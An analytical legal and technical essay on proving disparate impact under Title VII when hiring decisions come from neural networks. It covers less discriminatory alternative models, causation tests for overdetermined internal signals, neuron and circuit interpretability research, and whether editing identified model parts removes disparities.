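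Upstart has the better statistical argument, because a hard test affects both models. Under the monitor's approach, noisier testing also oddly makes worse alternatives acceptable. But the monitor was right to ask whether a measurable difference matters in practice. When it compared two models on later loans, an alternative that had been 8.9 points worse on earlier data was only 0.4 points worse. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the team had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's inputs.

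Relman Colfax warned that a lender that insists on exactly equal performance will rarely, if ever, adopt a less discriminatory model. In its experience, such models often perform slightly worse, because developers have optimised the existing model for the chosen measure. Black and colleagues are more optimistic, and cite Upstart as a practical success.

The monitor faced the same gap in the records as an employer does. Upstart had repayment records only for approved borrowers, so nobody could check how accurate an alternative model was for the applicants Upstart had rejected.

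### Showing that a disparity was avoidable

Critics can fairly say that a better alternative shows a disparity was avoidable without showing what caused it. But the claimant can name the whole model when proving causation at the first stage, and showing that another model would have done as well doesn't require examining the network's internals. Black and colleagues add that *Griggs* aimed to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers", and a barrier is unnecessary if the employer could have avoided it at little or no cost.

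This answer is good enough for liability, but it covers only the avoidable part. If Q is the best alternative the firm could reasonably adopt, the comparison accounts for 14 of the 30 points but not the other 16.

Hindsight also complicates the comparison. Two models may look equally good before an employer chooses one, and only later data may show that the other has a smaller disparity. A claimant who can search thousands of models using the later data will often find one that looks better. Laufer and colleagues suggest judging past conduct by the data available before deployment, but they recognise that later data are more useful for preventing future harm. They also argue against punishing a company for testing and rejecting a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory, which can happen even in a good search.

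*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes that some researchers see multiplicity as a source of arbitrary predictions. If two equally accurate models disagree about an applicant, that person may be turned down for a job because of a random seed. Reducing the disparity between groups doesn't give them a better explanation for the rejection.

### Choosing a model by its group outcomes

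An employer that picks a model because more Black applicants pass might face a claim of intentional discrimination from someone else. Black and colleagues reply that developers can restrict their use of group data to testing finished models, so no model receives an applicant's race or bases a decision on it.

They distinguish this from *Ricci*, where the candidates had already prepared for and taken the exam. In that case, the Supreme Court accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it fairly for everyone. They also distinguish *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Court rejected admissions policies that used race in decisions about individual students. That case concerned the Constitution, which does not directly govern most private employers.

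This reading of *Ricci* is convincing for a model that nobody has used yet, but less secure if an employer replaces a model after learning how it scored current applicants. Relying on multiplicity, the existence of several equally accurate models, also creates a tension. The employer can choose a model with a smaller disparity without giving up a better one, but the group outcomes may then be its only reason for the choice. A court that distrusts decisions made with race in mind could object.

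Directly training a model to reduce disparities carries more legal risk because it often requires group data during training. Black and colleagues therefore focus on searches that use those data only for testing. Upstart says it has since developed a method in which a second model detects group disparities and provides feedback to reduce them, but the monitor did not validate this method.

### How effective the alternative must be

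The legal standard for ε is unclear. Relman Colfax collected several versions, including a lending rule whose test is whether other means could "reasonably" achieve the business need as well. The *Uniform Guidelines* refer to procedures that are "substantially equally valid". Some courts require an "equally effective" alternative, a phrase associated with *Wards Cove*, but one federal court interpreted that phrase as requiring comparable, not identical, effectiveness.

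*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that financial institutions have developed their own rules for accepting an alternative model. Some accept a loss of one or two percentage points on their chosen measure. Others accept an alternative whose performance is within the current model's confidence interval, or one that still outperforms an earlier version of their system. The last rule seems reasonable, because a company that was content with the earlier version would struggle to call the same performance inadequate now.

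The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion is stricter, since it requires an alternative to be equally effective and takes cost into account. Upstart's Model 2 would probably fail this test because of its estimated effect on partners' profits. The random forests in Laufer and colleagues' experiment might pass, since they improved on both measures and would cost little to retrain. An employer that uses a large language model can't train 100 versions cheaply, but it may be able to compare several vendors' products at a reasonable cost.

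### Models that differ in one design choice

Most searches reveal little about causes because the alternatives differ in several ways. Relman Colfax could change both the inputs and the training settings, so the improvement from Model 2 doesn't show which change was responsible. If two models differ in only one choice, the difference between their disparities measures the effect of that choice. The matched models from before and after alignment training came close to differing in only one choice.

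Upstart's case included a missed opportunity to do the same. Before the monitoring began, Upstart had switched from grouping colleges by students' average admission-test scores to grouping them by graduates' income. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group had the same average as other colleges. In its 2021 report, Relman Colfax said it had not tested how these changes affected its results.

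A developer could separate the two effects by training three models on the same data. Suppose the disparity is 14 points with test scores, 15 with unadjusted incomes and 11 with adjusted incomes. Switching to incomes raised the disparity by 1 point, and the adjustment then lowered it by 4. Comparing only the first and third models would show a 3-point improvement and hide the increase caused by switching to incomes.

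The developer would need to train each version several times, because a different random seed could easily produce a 1-point change. If the 4-point effect persisted and a lender refused to make the adjustment, a claimant could use the same experiment to identify the choice responsible and propose an alternative.

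## The view that no single part can be named

Most of the methods so far assume that someone can trace a disparity to something smaller than the whole model, such as an input, a circuit or a design choice. Sceptics reply that a disparity can come from how the parts work together, much as a traffic jam can form without any one driver causing it. If they are right, a learned model may not contain the particular practice that a claimant has to name.

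### Why legal scholars doubted the fit

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, the best-known statement of the problem, Barocas and Selbst (2016) argue that discrimination by a data-driven model is usually an unintended "emergent property" of the algorithm's use, not something its programmers chose. That makes its source "unusually hard to identify" and hard to explain to a court.

Pauline Kim described a similar problem in 2017 but was more hopeful about solving it. Disparate-impact doctrine developed around written tests and seniority systems, which were easy to identify and raised no difficult question of causation. Nobody wrote down a learned model's criteria or gave reasons for them. Kim also saw a circularity at the second stage of a claim. Developers build these models by searching for correlations with job performance, so if a correlation were enough to prove job relatedness, almost any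 competent model would pass. That is a fair objection to relying on a correlation in the training data, though a correlation among people hired later would be stronger evidence.

Kim argued that Title VII covers biased algorithms directly, because one passage forbids employers to "classify" applicants in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities because of race or sex. The employer would then have to prove that its model was statistically valid and substantively meaningful. On this reading, a claimant would mostly not need to identify a responsible part, because the classification scheme is the whole model. But relying on Kim's reading would be risky for a claimant, because many courts have assumed that the passage means the same as ordinary disparate-impact doctrine.

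Another, technical reason for doubt is that a deep network combines and recombines its inputs until nobody can easily express its parameters in terms of them. Scherer, King and Mrkonich, in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, conclude that the parameters are in some sense the true predictors, and that the inputs are only raw material. They are right about how the network calculates, but an auditor can still change an input and see whether the decision changes.

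Some lawyers see less of a problem. In *A Title VII Dead End?*, Burris (2022) considered software that uses machine learning to monitor employees, and found no difficulty at the first stage beyond the usual trouble with statistics. The obstacles came later, in the employer's defence and the search for alternatives. However, Burris treated the software as a single practice, and sceptics doubt that claimants can identify anything more specific.

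### Two signals that always fire together

Suppose the network in the running example contains two internal signals. Each is active exactly when an applicant has a career gap and no referral, so both are active for 40% of group A and 10% of group B. Each active signal adds one point to a rejection score, and the network rejects anyone with at least one point.

| Signals disabled | Group A rejected | Group B rejected | Disparity |
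|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Signal 1 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Signal 2 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

An expert who disabled the two signals one at a time could truthfully testify that neither made any difference, even though together they produce the entire disparity. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Their standard example is a house in the path of two fires, either of which alone would have burned it down.

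The usual legal test of causation is whether something is a but-for cause, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without it. This is the idea behind changing "one thing at a time" in *Bostock*. Neither signal alone is a but-for cause of any rejection, but the two together are.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different test in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, called the NESS test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that were actually present. For a rejected applicant, one such set consists of signal 1 and the rule that one point leads to rejection. This set is sufficient without signal 2 but not without signal 1, so signal 1 is a cause. By the same reasoning, signal 2 is also a cause.

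The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl put similar ideas into mathematical form. They describe a situation with equations, which here need only one line:

rejected = 1 if signal 1 + signal 2 ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

Simplified, their definition of an actual cause has three conditions:

1. The proposed cause and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the proposed cause would have prevented the outcome if certain other variables had stayed fixed.
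3. No smaller part of the proposed cause meets the second condition.

The answer depends on which values those other variables may be held at. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition of causation allows hypothetical values within limits. An analyst can therefore suppose that signal 2 was off, in which case signal 1 determines the outcome. The same reasoning applies to signal 2, so each signal counts as a cause. Halpern's 2015 revision allows only the values that the variables actually had. Signal 2 was on, so changing signal 1 alone does not change the outcome. The cause is then the pair, and each signal is only part of it.

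These accounts all concern single events, whereas a disparity is a difference between rates. An analyst could connect the two by counting how many rejections each signal caused in each group. On the but-for test, signal 1 caused none. On the NESS test, signals 1 and 2 each caused all of them, and so each caused the full 30-point disparity. The total of 60 points is not a contradiction, because both signals can be causes of the same rejection.

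In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a way to assign shares of responsibility. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the proposed cause decisive. For signal 1, k is 1 because switching off signal 2 is enough, so signal 1's responsibility is one half. Half of the 30 points is 15, which is also signal 1's Shapley value.

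A strict but-for test seems wrong for duplicated practices. If the agency in *Teal* had given two examinations that the same candidates failed, dropping either one would have changed nothing. Under a but-for test, an employer could therefore protect a discriminatory examination by adding a copy of it. The Supreme Court's approach in *Teal* avoids this problem, because the Court looked at the pass rate on the examination itself and did not require the claimants to show who would have been promoted without it. By the same method, each signal has its own disparity of 40% against 10%, and a claimant could name either. An order to remove the disparity would still have to cover both.

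A related problem arises if signal 2 is a backup that stays off unless someone disables signal 1. Experiments on self-repair suggest that some parts of real networks behave this way. Signal 1 still isn't a cause under the but-for test, because the same people would have been rejected without it. Under Halpern's revised definition, we keep signal 2 at its actual value, off, and signal 1 counts as the cause. That is surely the better answer, because signal 2 played no part in the original decisions.

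An outcome can be overdetermined by a model's internal signals but not by its inputs. Every rejected applicant in this example would have passed without the career gap, because removing the gap switches off both signals. The gap is therefore a but-for cause of each rejection, even though neither signal is. Duplication inside the network is a serious problem for attributing the rejections to a mechanism, but much less of one for attributing them to an input.

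### Distributed representation and superposition

The two signals are separate objects, each with a clear meaning. Many researchers have doubted that networks contain parts like these. In a distributed representation, a concept corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit is part of many patterns.

Superposition is a more specific hypothesis about why this happens. According to it, when a network has too few neurons for the concepts it represents, unrelated concepts share neurons in combinations that minimize interference.

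Two neurons can hold three concepts this way. For example, a career gap could be the pattern (1, 0), a foreign degree (−0.5, 0.87) and an unusual hobby (−0.5, −0.87). A later part of the network can measure how strongly each pattern is present, just as researchers measure a direction. Each pattern scores about 1 against itself and about −0.5 against the other two, so a positive score shows that the concept is present. This fails when too many concepts appear together, because a CV with all three gives (0, 0), the same as a CV with none. But most concepts are absent from most texts, so a network could tolerate occasional failures.

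Suppose an auditor disables the first neuron to find out what the career gap contributes. The score for the gap disappears, but the scores for the degree and the hobby also fall, from 1 to about 0.76, so any change in the disparity could come from any of the three concepts. If real networks worked like this throughout, there would be no neuron, and perhaps no small group of neurons, that a claimant could accurately call the rule about career gaps.

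### The neuron findings of late 2026

Several recent publications have weakened this part of the sceptics' case. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had earlier helped to find some of that evidence. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape common to both.

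Cammarata's essay also reports preliminary audits of a language model, Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of its neuron "poles" (the positive or the negative values of a neuron) had one main job, and another 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata warns against relying on the exact figure, because it depends on how much weak activity an auditor includes and on what counts as one job. Many apparent mixtures can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

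Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme, reached a compatible result using a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

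Shone and Dunlap's findings about facts partly support the sceptics. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an auditor could still interpret them. A representation can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be understandable. If a model stores its treatment of career gaps in the same way, an expert may be able to explain it to a court without being able to point to one place where it happens.

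A harmful outcome may involve a very large number of neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised sections of a Qwen model raised its loss in predicting text by only 2.9%. The researchers take this as evidence that a few strong activations account for most of the model's predictive performance, though they accept that some neurons have unrelated meanings.

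inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 for each token of text. Nobody could present a list of that length as an employment practice. But the figure covers everything the model needs in order to predict ordinary text, and a decision to reject an applicant might depend on far less.

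Others doubt the broader claim. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's post as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts current understanding of the best models' inner workings below 0.01%. Hilton's figure would matter more if a claimant had to understand the entire model, but attributing one disparity is a narrower task, and neurons already seem useful for tasks of that size. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that developers had hidden in a model, and that using neurons to change the model's behaviour worked about as well as methods that require extra training. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to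 decompose whole models and towards finding the root causes of particular unwanted behaviours.

The new evidence is stronger against the argument from superposition than against the argument from overdetermination. The late-2026 studies mostly measured what a neuron means, which is different from the effect it has on its own. In the two-signal example, each signal has one job that a researcher could describe in a single sentence, but disabling only one of them still leaves the disparity at 30 points.

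### How courts have applied the inseparability clause

Rutherglen's guide for federal judges, *Major Issues in the Federal Law of Employment Discrimination* (2012), presents the inseparability clause as an alternative way to prove the first stage of a claim. The employer can still reply that the practice did not cause the disparity.

Rutherglen also reads the 1991 Act as having removed a choice that *Teal* left open, between attacking a single step and attacking the overall result. On this reading, claimants must now challenge each separable element independently. That could undermine the simple strategy of naming the whole model, because if an employer can show that its model has separable elements, the claimant may have to choose one.

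Claimants have succeeded with the clause when employers relied heavily on personal judgment. In *McClain v. Lufkin Industries* (2008), a federal appeals court treated a Texas manufacturer's promotion process as one practice because white managers had made the decisions at their own discretion. In *Chin v. Port Authority* (2012), another appeals court let Asian American police officers who had been passed over for promotion challenge a process of several steps as a whole.

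Claimants have failed when the employer's process had visible parts. In *EEOC v. Freeman* (2013), an events company checked applicants' criminal and credit histories under several rules. The EEOC challenged the checks as a whole, and a district judge in Maryland faulted it for not identifying which rules had caused the disparity. An appeals court later upheld the result because of errors in the expert evidence. In *Davis v. Cintas* (2013), an applicant who challenged a uniform company's entire hiring system lost on this point for not showing that its stages were inseparable.

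From the outside, a hiring network resembles Freeman's background checks, because it uses a list of distinct facts about each applicant. Internally, it is more like the managers at Lufkin, who combined everything they knew into one judgment. The clause refers to the elements of a "decision-making process", which suggests that the network's internal workings matter more, but no court appears to have ruled on this for a neural network.

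### Height and weight in *Dothard*

The most useful precedent may be *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a U.S. Supreme Court case in which the parts were easy to separate. Alabama had rejected Dianne Rawlinson for a job as a prison guard. State law required guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. The height rule alone would have excluded 33.29% of American women, the weight rule alone 22.29%, and the two together 41.13%, with far smaller effects on men. Alabama argued that the rules measured strength. The Court replied that the state could test strength directly, and held that the combined requirements violated Title VII.

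These figures contain a case of overdetermination. The two separate percentages add up to 55.58%, and subtracting 41.13% leaves 14.45%, the share of women who failed both rules. These women would still have been excluded if only one of the rules had been dropped.

Rutherglen explains that when Congress passed the 1991 Act, it designated one memorandum as the only legislative history that courts may use for the disparate-impact provisions. That memorandum cites the height and weight requirements in *Dothard* as an example of "functionally-integrated practices" that a court may analyse as one. Both requirements were part of a single attempt to measure strength.

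This differs from inseparability. The Court in *Dothard* had separate figures for height and weight, so the two rules were plainly separable, but their common purpose united them. A court that follows the memorandum could therefore group the elements of a model by what they do, even if an engineer can separate them. A stricter court might reply that the memorandum cannot override the statute, which still requires proof that separation is impossible.

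### Whether an editable model can be separated

An employer's best argument is that engineers can disable any unit in a network and measure the result, which they could never do with a manager, so separation is routine. Progress in interpretability would strengthen this argument and could prevent claimants from relying on the clause. It would also help them name a part, so they would not necessarily be worse off.

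The claimant can answer that switching a unit off is not the same as analysing its contribution separately. In another network with the same rejection rates, signal 1 could reject 30% of group A and 5% of group B, and signal 2 could reject another 10% of group A and another 5% of group B.

| Reduction in disparity | Signals reject different people | Signals reject the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling signal 1 alone | 25 points | 0 points |
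| Disabling signal 2 alone | 5 points | 0 points |
| Sum of the separate effects | 30 points | 0 points |
| Disabling both | 30 points | 30 points |

If the signals reject different people, their separate effects add up to the joint effect, so an expert can study each signal alone and report what it contributed. If they reject the same people, studying them separately finds no effect from either one and misses the whole disparity. Courts could reasonably test separability by comparing the sum of the effects of removing each part alone with the effect of removing them together. If the two are close, the parts are separable for the purpose of attributing the disparity. If not, the claimant should be able to rely on the clause, however easy the model is to edit.

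A weakness of the test is that its result depends on which parts the expert chooses. Under the approach to *Dothard*, a court should probably treat signals 1 and 2 as a single part that detects applicants with a gap and no referral, since both signals apply the same criterion. The claimant would then have found a specific practice and would not need the clause.

An employer might also divide the model too finely. A neuron seems even less like an element of a decision process than a single question on Duke Power's intelligence test does. The possibility of editing the model also shouldn't count for much when only the vendor can edit it. A claimant without the weights cannot prove whether the elements are separable. A court could fairly refuse to let a vendor argue that they are separable if the vendor withholds the weights needed to test that argument.

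### Where the notion of a specific practice fails

A rule that depends on an interaction between traits can still be a specific practice. "Reject applicants with a gap and no referral" is one, however an analyst divides the disparity between the firm's two traits. A specific practice is harder to identify when a decision depends on many inputs at once, in combinations that change from one applicant to the next. Any accurate description of the rule would then be about as long as the model, and an employer could defend the rule only by defending the model.

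Duplication is manageable too, as long as someone can find all the copies and they share a function. The problem is more serious when the same rejections arise by different routes, such as career gaps in one part of the network and postcodes in another. Removing only one route changes little, and a court could not treat the two as one criterion, as it could with height and weight when both stood for strength.

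It is hard to say whether a part of a model is justified when it serves many purposes. Suppose a network uses one group of neurons to process the dates on a CV, both to detect career gaps and to calculate years of experience. Disabling the group might cut the disparity from 30 points to 12, but the network could then no longer distinguish beginners from experienced applicants. The intervention shows that the group matters without isolating a practice that the employer could give up. The employer could also justify the same neurons by pointing out that they are needed to calculate experience, which nobody has challenged.

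The last condition concerns human choices more than the model's internals. Because nobody chose the individual weights, many internal parts have no rationale to examine and no decision to reverse. But the employer chose to use the model, and somebody chose its target and training data. If no smaller part has a stable effect of its own or a purpose anyone can state, those choices are the only practices that can be named.

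## Whether changing the named internal part removes the disparity

Researchers can test whether part of a model has a stable effect of its own by changing that part and seeing what happens to the disparity. Those who attribute the disparity to an internal mechanism expect it to shrink with little else changing. Skeptics who say that no part can be named expect other parts to produce the disparity instead, unrelated abilities to get worse, or the mechanism to appear elsewhere in the model when the vendor retrains it.

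Few experiments have tested whether changing the named part removes a disparity in hiring decisions. Most of the evidence comes from logic puzzles, facts and word associations, so it mainly shows how far to trust the methods.

### Whether another circuit explains the behaviour equally well

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search completely. They trained one with six hidden units to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then tested every possible circuit in the network by removing everything else, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly.

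Each circuit also had many possible descriptions. For example, "exactly one" can be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both give the same answers, but through different intermediate steps. On average, about 536 such descriptions fitted a circuit's internal values, so this tiny network had more than 45,000 explanations across all its circuits.

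Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. But training a small network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models perform a huge number of tasks, so the figures from single-task networks may exaggerate the problem for language models.

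Each of these circuits could produce the behaviour alone. This complicates a claimant's case because disabling one may leave another active, as with the two duplicate signals.

Another kind of non-uniqueness is less harmful. An essay from Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) investigated how many neurons such a change requires, using three small models and two-step questions, such as going from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they have when the model answers only the first step. The model then preferred the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Changing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

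Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the answer on their own. This was more common when the model had been less confident in its original answer.

Changing either subset was enough to change the original answer, so both were but-for causes of it. Likewise, dropping either of the two conditions in the firm's screen would change who gets rejected. Title VII doesn't require the challenged practice to be the only cause of the disparity.

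### Whether two experts would agree

Even if several circuits exist, experts might agree on what the model is doing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in a simple copying task, where the model is given A B C D and then A B C, and has to produce D. They searched for the responsible circuit using common words, rare words and mixtures, and repeated each search three times in five models.

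The 75 resulting circuits contained different connections but seemed to perform the same computation. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small networks to follow two different rules, and their tests detected the difference, so it is less likely that they missed a difference in the copying task.

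Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Mahale imagined two analysts who examine the same model with the same software but choose different reasonable settings, and tried 15,840 combinations of settings on GPT-2 and a task about identifying the right person in a sentence. Just under half produced a circuit. Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into the kind of statement the EU's AI Act might require from a developer.

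Two statements about which components were responsible for the behaviour disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers, and the next most common to a few in the late layers. A typical pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Requiring everyone to use the same evaluation metric reduced disagreement to 59%.

The circuits still contained some information. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the statements disagreed 27% of the time, against 42% for random circuits.

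Mahale also found that the circuits did not succeed on the same examples more often than chance would predict, which seems to contradict the idea that different circuits perform one computation. But the smallest circuits got only about half the examples right, so many of them were poor explanations. The two studies also differ in that Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept one search method, whereas Mahale changed the method.

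Opposing experts in a lawsuit would probably choose different methods, so Mahale's result is the more relevant warning, though it covers only one small model and one task. A court could reduce the problem by asking both experts to use their circuits to predict what the model will do with new applicants. If the predictions match, it matters less that the circuits contain different connections.

### Whether editing the located part works better than editing elsewhere

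In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the assumption that engineers should edit the part of a model that stores the relevant information. They used GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, and 652 facts for which it gave the correct answer.

To locate a fact such as "Paris is in France", researchers scrambled a model's representation of "Paris", which made the model much less likely to answer "France". They then restored the original internal values a few layers at a time. If restoring certain layers made "France" likely again, those layers apparently carried the fact. Next, the researchers edited the model at different layers to make it give a false answer, and checked whether the edits worked best at the layers that had seemed to carry the fact.

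Results on where the model stored a fact did not predict how well editing would work. At the layer that engineers usually edited, success had a slightly negative correlation with these location results (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location results raised this only to 94.8%. The location results also helped little when the aim was to erase a fact.

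Hase and colleagues suggested that finding where a model carries information is a different task from finding the best place to change its output. An early edit can affect everything that follows, and a later edit can override earlier computation. They did not conclude that the location method was wrong.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a related problem in attributing a model's truthfulness to specific attention heads. Earlier researchers had identified 16 of the model's 1,024 heads as important for truthfulness. A standard edit worked much better at those heads than at 16 random ones, which looked like strong evidence that the choice of heads mattered. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set, the random heads did about as well as the chosen ones, and both nearly matched adjusting the whole model.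 When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five of the edits worked as well as adjusting the whole model.

An edit that adds new behaviour can remove a disparity when applied to many different parts of a model, including parts that did not cause it. A firm could eliminate its disparity by adding points to group A's final scores, but that wouldn't show that the final calculation had caused the disparity. For the same reason, Karvonen and Marks's successful edit of race and gender directions does not show where the bias arose. To identify a cause, an expert should disable the part or replace its values with ordinary ones from another applicant, rather than train a correction.

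Later work suggests that location does matter when the goal is permanent removal. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose where models would store information, so they didn't have to guess. They trained the models on invented people's phone numbers, email addresses and other details, and let the data about each group of people change only a particular 5% of the adjustable parameters. They then tested methods for making the models forget some of the people.

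Existing methods mostly changed the wrong parameters, and special attacks could recover the information, although the methods appeared to work when Boglioni and colleagues looked only at the models' answers. When the researchers gave a simple method the correct location, it removed the information much more thoroughly. This is good evidence that a precise edit can be better, but the researchers had put the information in a known place. A hiring model's treatment of career gaps may not have such a clear location.

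### When later layers compensate

Disabling the part responsible for a disparity may not reduce the disparity, because other parts of the network can compensate. Yavuz describes two earlier findings of this self-repair. Kevin Wang and colleagues found "backup" attention heads that take over when researchers disable the main ones. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that later layers can compensate for a disabled earlier layer, and called this the Hydra effect.

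Suppose one attention head produces 20 of the 30 points of disparity in the firm's network. An auditor disables it, which causes later layers to produce 12 points of new disparity. The total falls only from 30 points to 22, so the head seems to have contributed 8 points instead of 20.

The head contributed 20 points to the disparity in the decisions that applicants actually received, but the firm would reduce the disparity by only 8 points if it disabled the head and made no other change. The auditor can measure the first figure by holding the backup parts at their values from the original run, and the second by letting them respond normally. Both figures are useful, because an employer that reported only the 8 points would understate the head's role in past decisions, and a claimant who reported only the 20 would overstate the benefit of removing it.

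### What else breaks

An intervention that reduces a disparity should also leave the model's other abilities intact. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) tested this in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2.

The researchers gave the models the beginnings of sentences about nationalities and occupations, such as "Afghan people are so". They ranked the connections between internal parts by their estimated effect on the bias, then replaced the usual values of the highest-ranked connections with values from a more neutral sentence. They changed about 1.2% of the connections in GPT-2 Small and less than 0.2% in the other two models. They then tested whether the models could still recognise acceptable grammar and identify the names of people and places.

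| Model and type of bias | Change in bias | Change in grammar score | Change in name-finding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, nationality | −35.9% | −22.6% | −20.4% |
| GPT-2 Large, nationality | +8.9% | −3.1% | −6.0% |
| GPT-2 Large, nationality, reworded | −71.3% | −4.7% | −3.4% |
| Llama-2, nationality, reworded | −35.4% | −0.01% | +0.01% |
| Llama-2, gender | −28.8% | −5.7% | −6.3% |

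The damage in GPT-2 Small was severe, and one intervention in GPT-2 Large increased the bias. Chandna and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between reducing bias and keeping other abilities. But in their Llama-2 results, one intervention reduced nationality bias by about a third with almost no loss of other abilities.

The study is hard to apply to a disparity claim for two reasons. First, the researchers do not report what happens when they make the same change to an equal number of random connections, so some of the damage might come from disturbing any 400 connections in a small model. Second, their main measure of bias, the total probability of positive or male words among the ten most likely next words, can fall without the difference between two groups shrinking.

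Shan and Mueller's test of occupational stereotypes had a more suitable control, since it also measured how well the model recognised which names were typical of which groups. For race, disabling one set of features reduced the stereotype score by 34%, while accuracy on names fell only from 94.9% to 92.9%. This suggests that a model can lose part of a stereotype without losing the demographic information behind it.

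The improvement was uneven across occupations. Stereotypes weakened for developers and engineers but grew stronger for janitors and carpenters. A hiring tool with the same pattern might become fairer for office jobs and less fair for manual ones, even as its average disparity fell.

The results also depended on the wording of the task. Shan and Mueller first asked the model to write the race after each occupation. When they asked for it before the occupation, every intervention on racial features increased the stereotype score and reduced accuracy on names. An employer that relied on the first result could therefore increase stereotyping by changing its prompt format.

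For education, the same method increased the bias by 75%, because the model began to answer "bachelor's degree" too often. For teachers, it originally answered "bachelor's degree" 75% of the time and "master's degree" 25% of the time, but after the intervention it always answered "bachelor's degree".

Results were better on a separate test, in which the model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. On 240 examples that contradicted a gender stereotype, disabling gender features raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%. Accuracy across all examples rose too, from 78.5% to 81.4%.

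How much an intervention damages a model's other abilities may depend on the model as well as on the intervention. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models using the same data and the same three removal methods. With every method, models that stored different kinds of knowledge more separately lost less of what they were supposed to keep. If this applies to hiring models, a developer could make later corrections easier by building a model with more separate internal parts.

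### Whether the part survives retraining

A disparate-impact claim may cover several years, during which a vendor may update its model many times. Chandna and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by fine-tuning their models, which means training them further on new text. One set of text was Shakespeare, which had nothing to do with the nationalities in the test. They report that fine-tuning on Shakespeare left the bias unchanged but noticeably changed the highest-ranked connections.

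When the researchers put "As expected" before the sentences about nationalities, the search identified almost entirely different connections. The connections it identified for gender bias were more consistent across two different sentences.

These findings do not prove that the mechanism moved, because Mahale's experiment shows that a search can produce very different circuits in a model that has not changed. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) gives one reason. A component's importance varies from one input to the next, even when researchers calculate it exactly, so the final circuit depends on which inputs they used. Chandna and colleagues would need to repeat the search on the original model with new sentences to see how much the circuit changes without fine-tuning.

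Better search methods can reduce this noise. The method in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found circuits at least as consistent as a standard method's when the researchers resampled the data. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports much greater consistency in image recognition. When its researchers repeated their search 40 times for each of 100 image categories, the circuits overlapped by 97% on average. But the model stayed the same throughout, so this does not show that the same circuit would reappear after retraining.

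The instability matters less if the claimant defines the practice by what it does rather than by the unit that does it. Suppose the firm's vendor replaces its network halfway through a two-year claim period. In the first version, disabling unit 12 reduces the disparity from 30 points to 10. In the second, it reduces the disparity only to 29. A claimant who had named unit 12 would have good evidence for the first year and almost none for the second.

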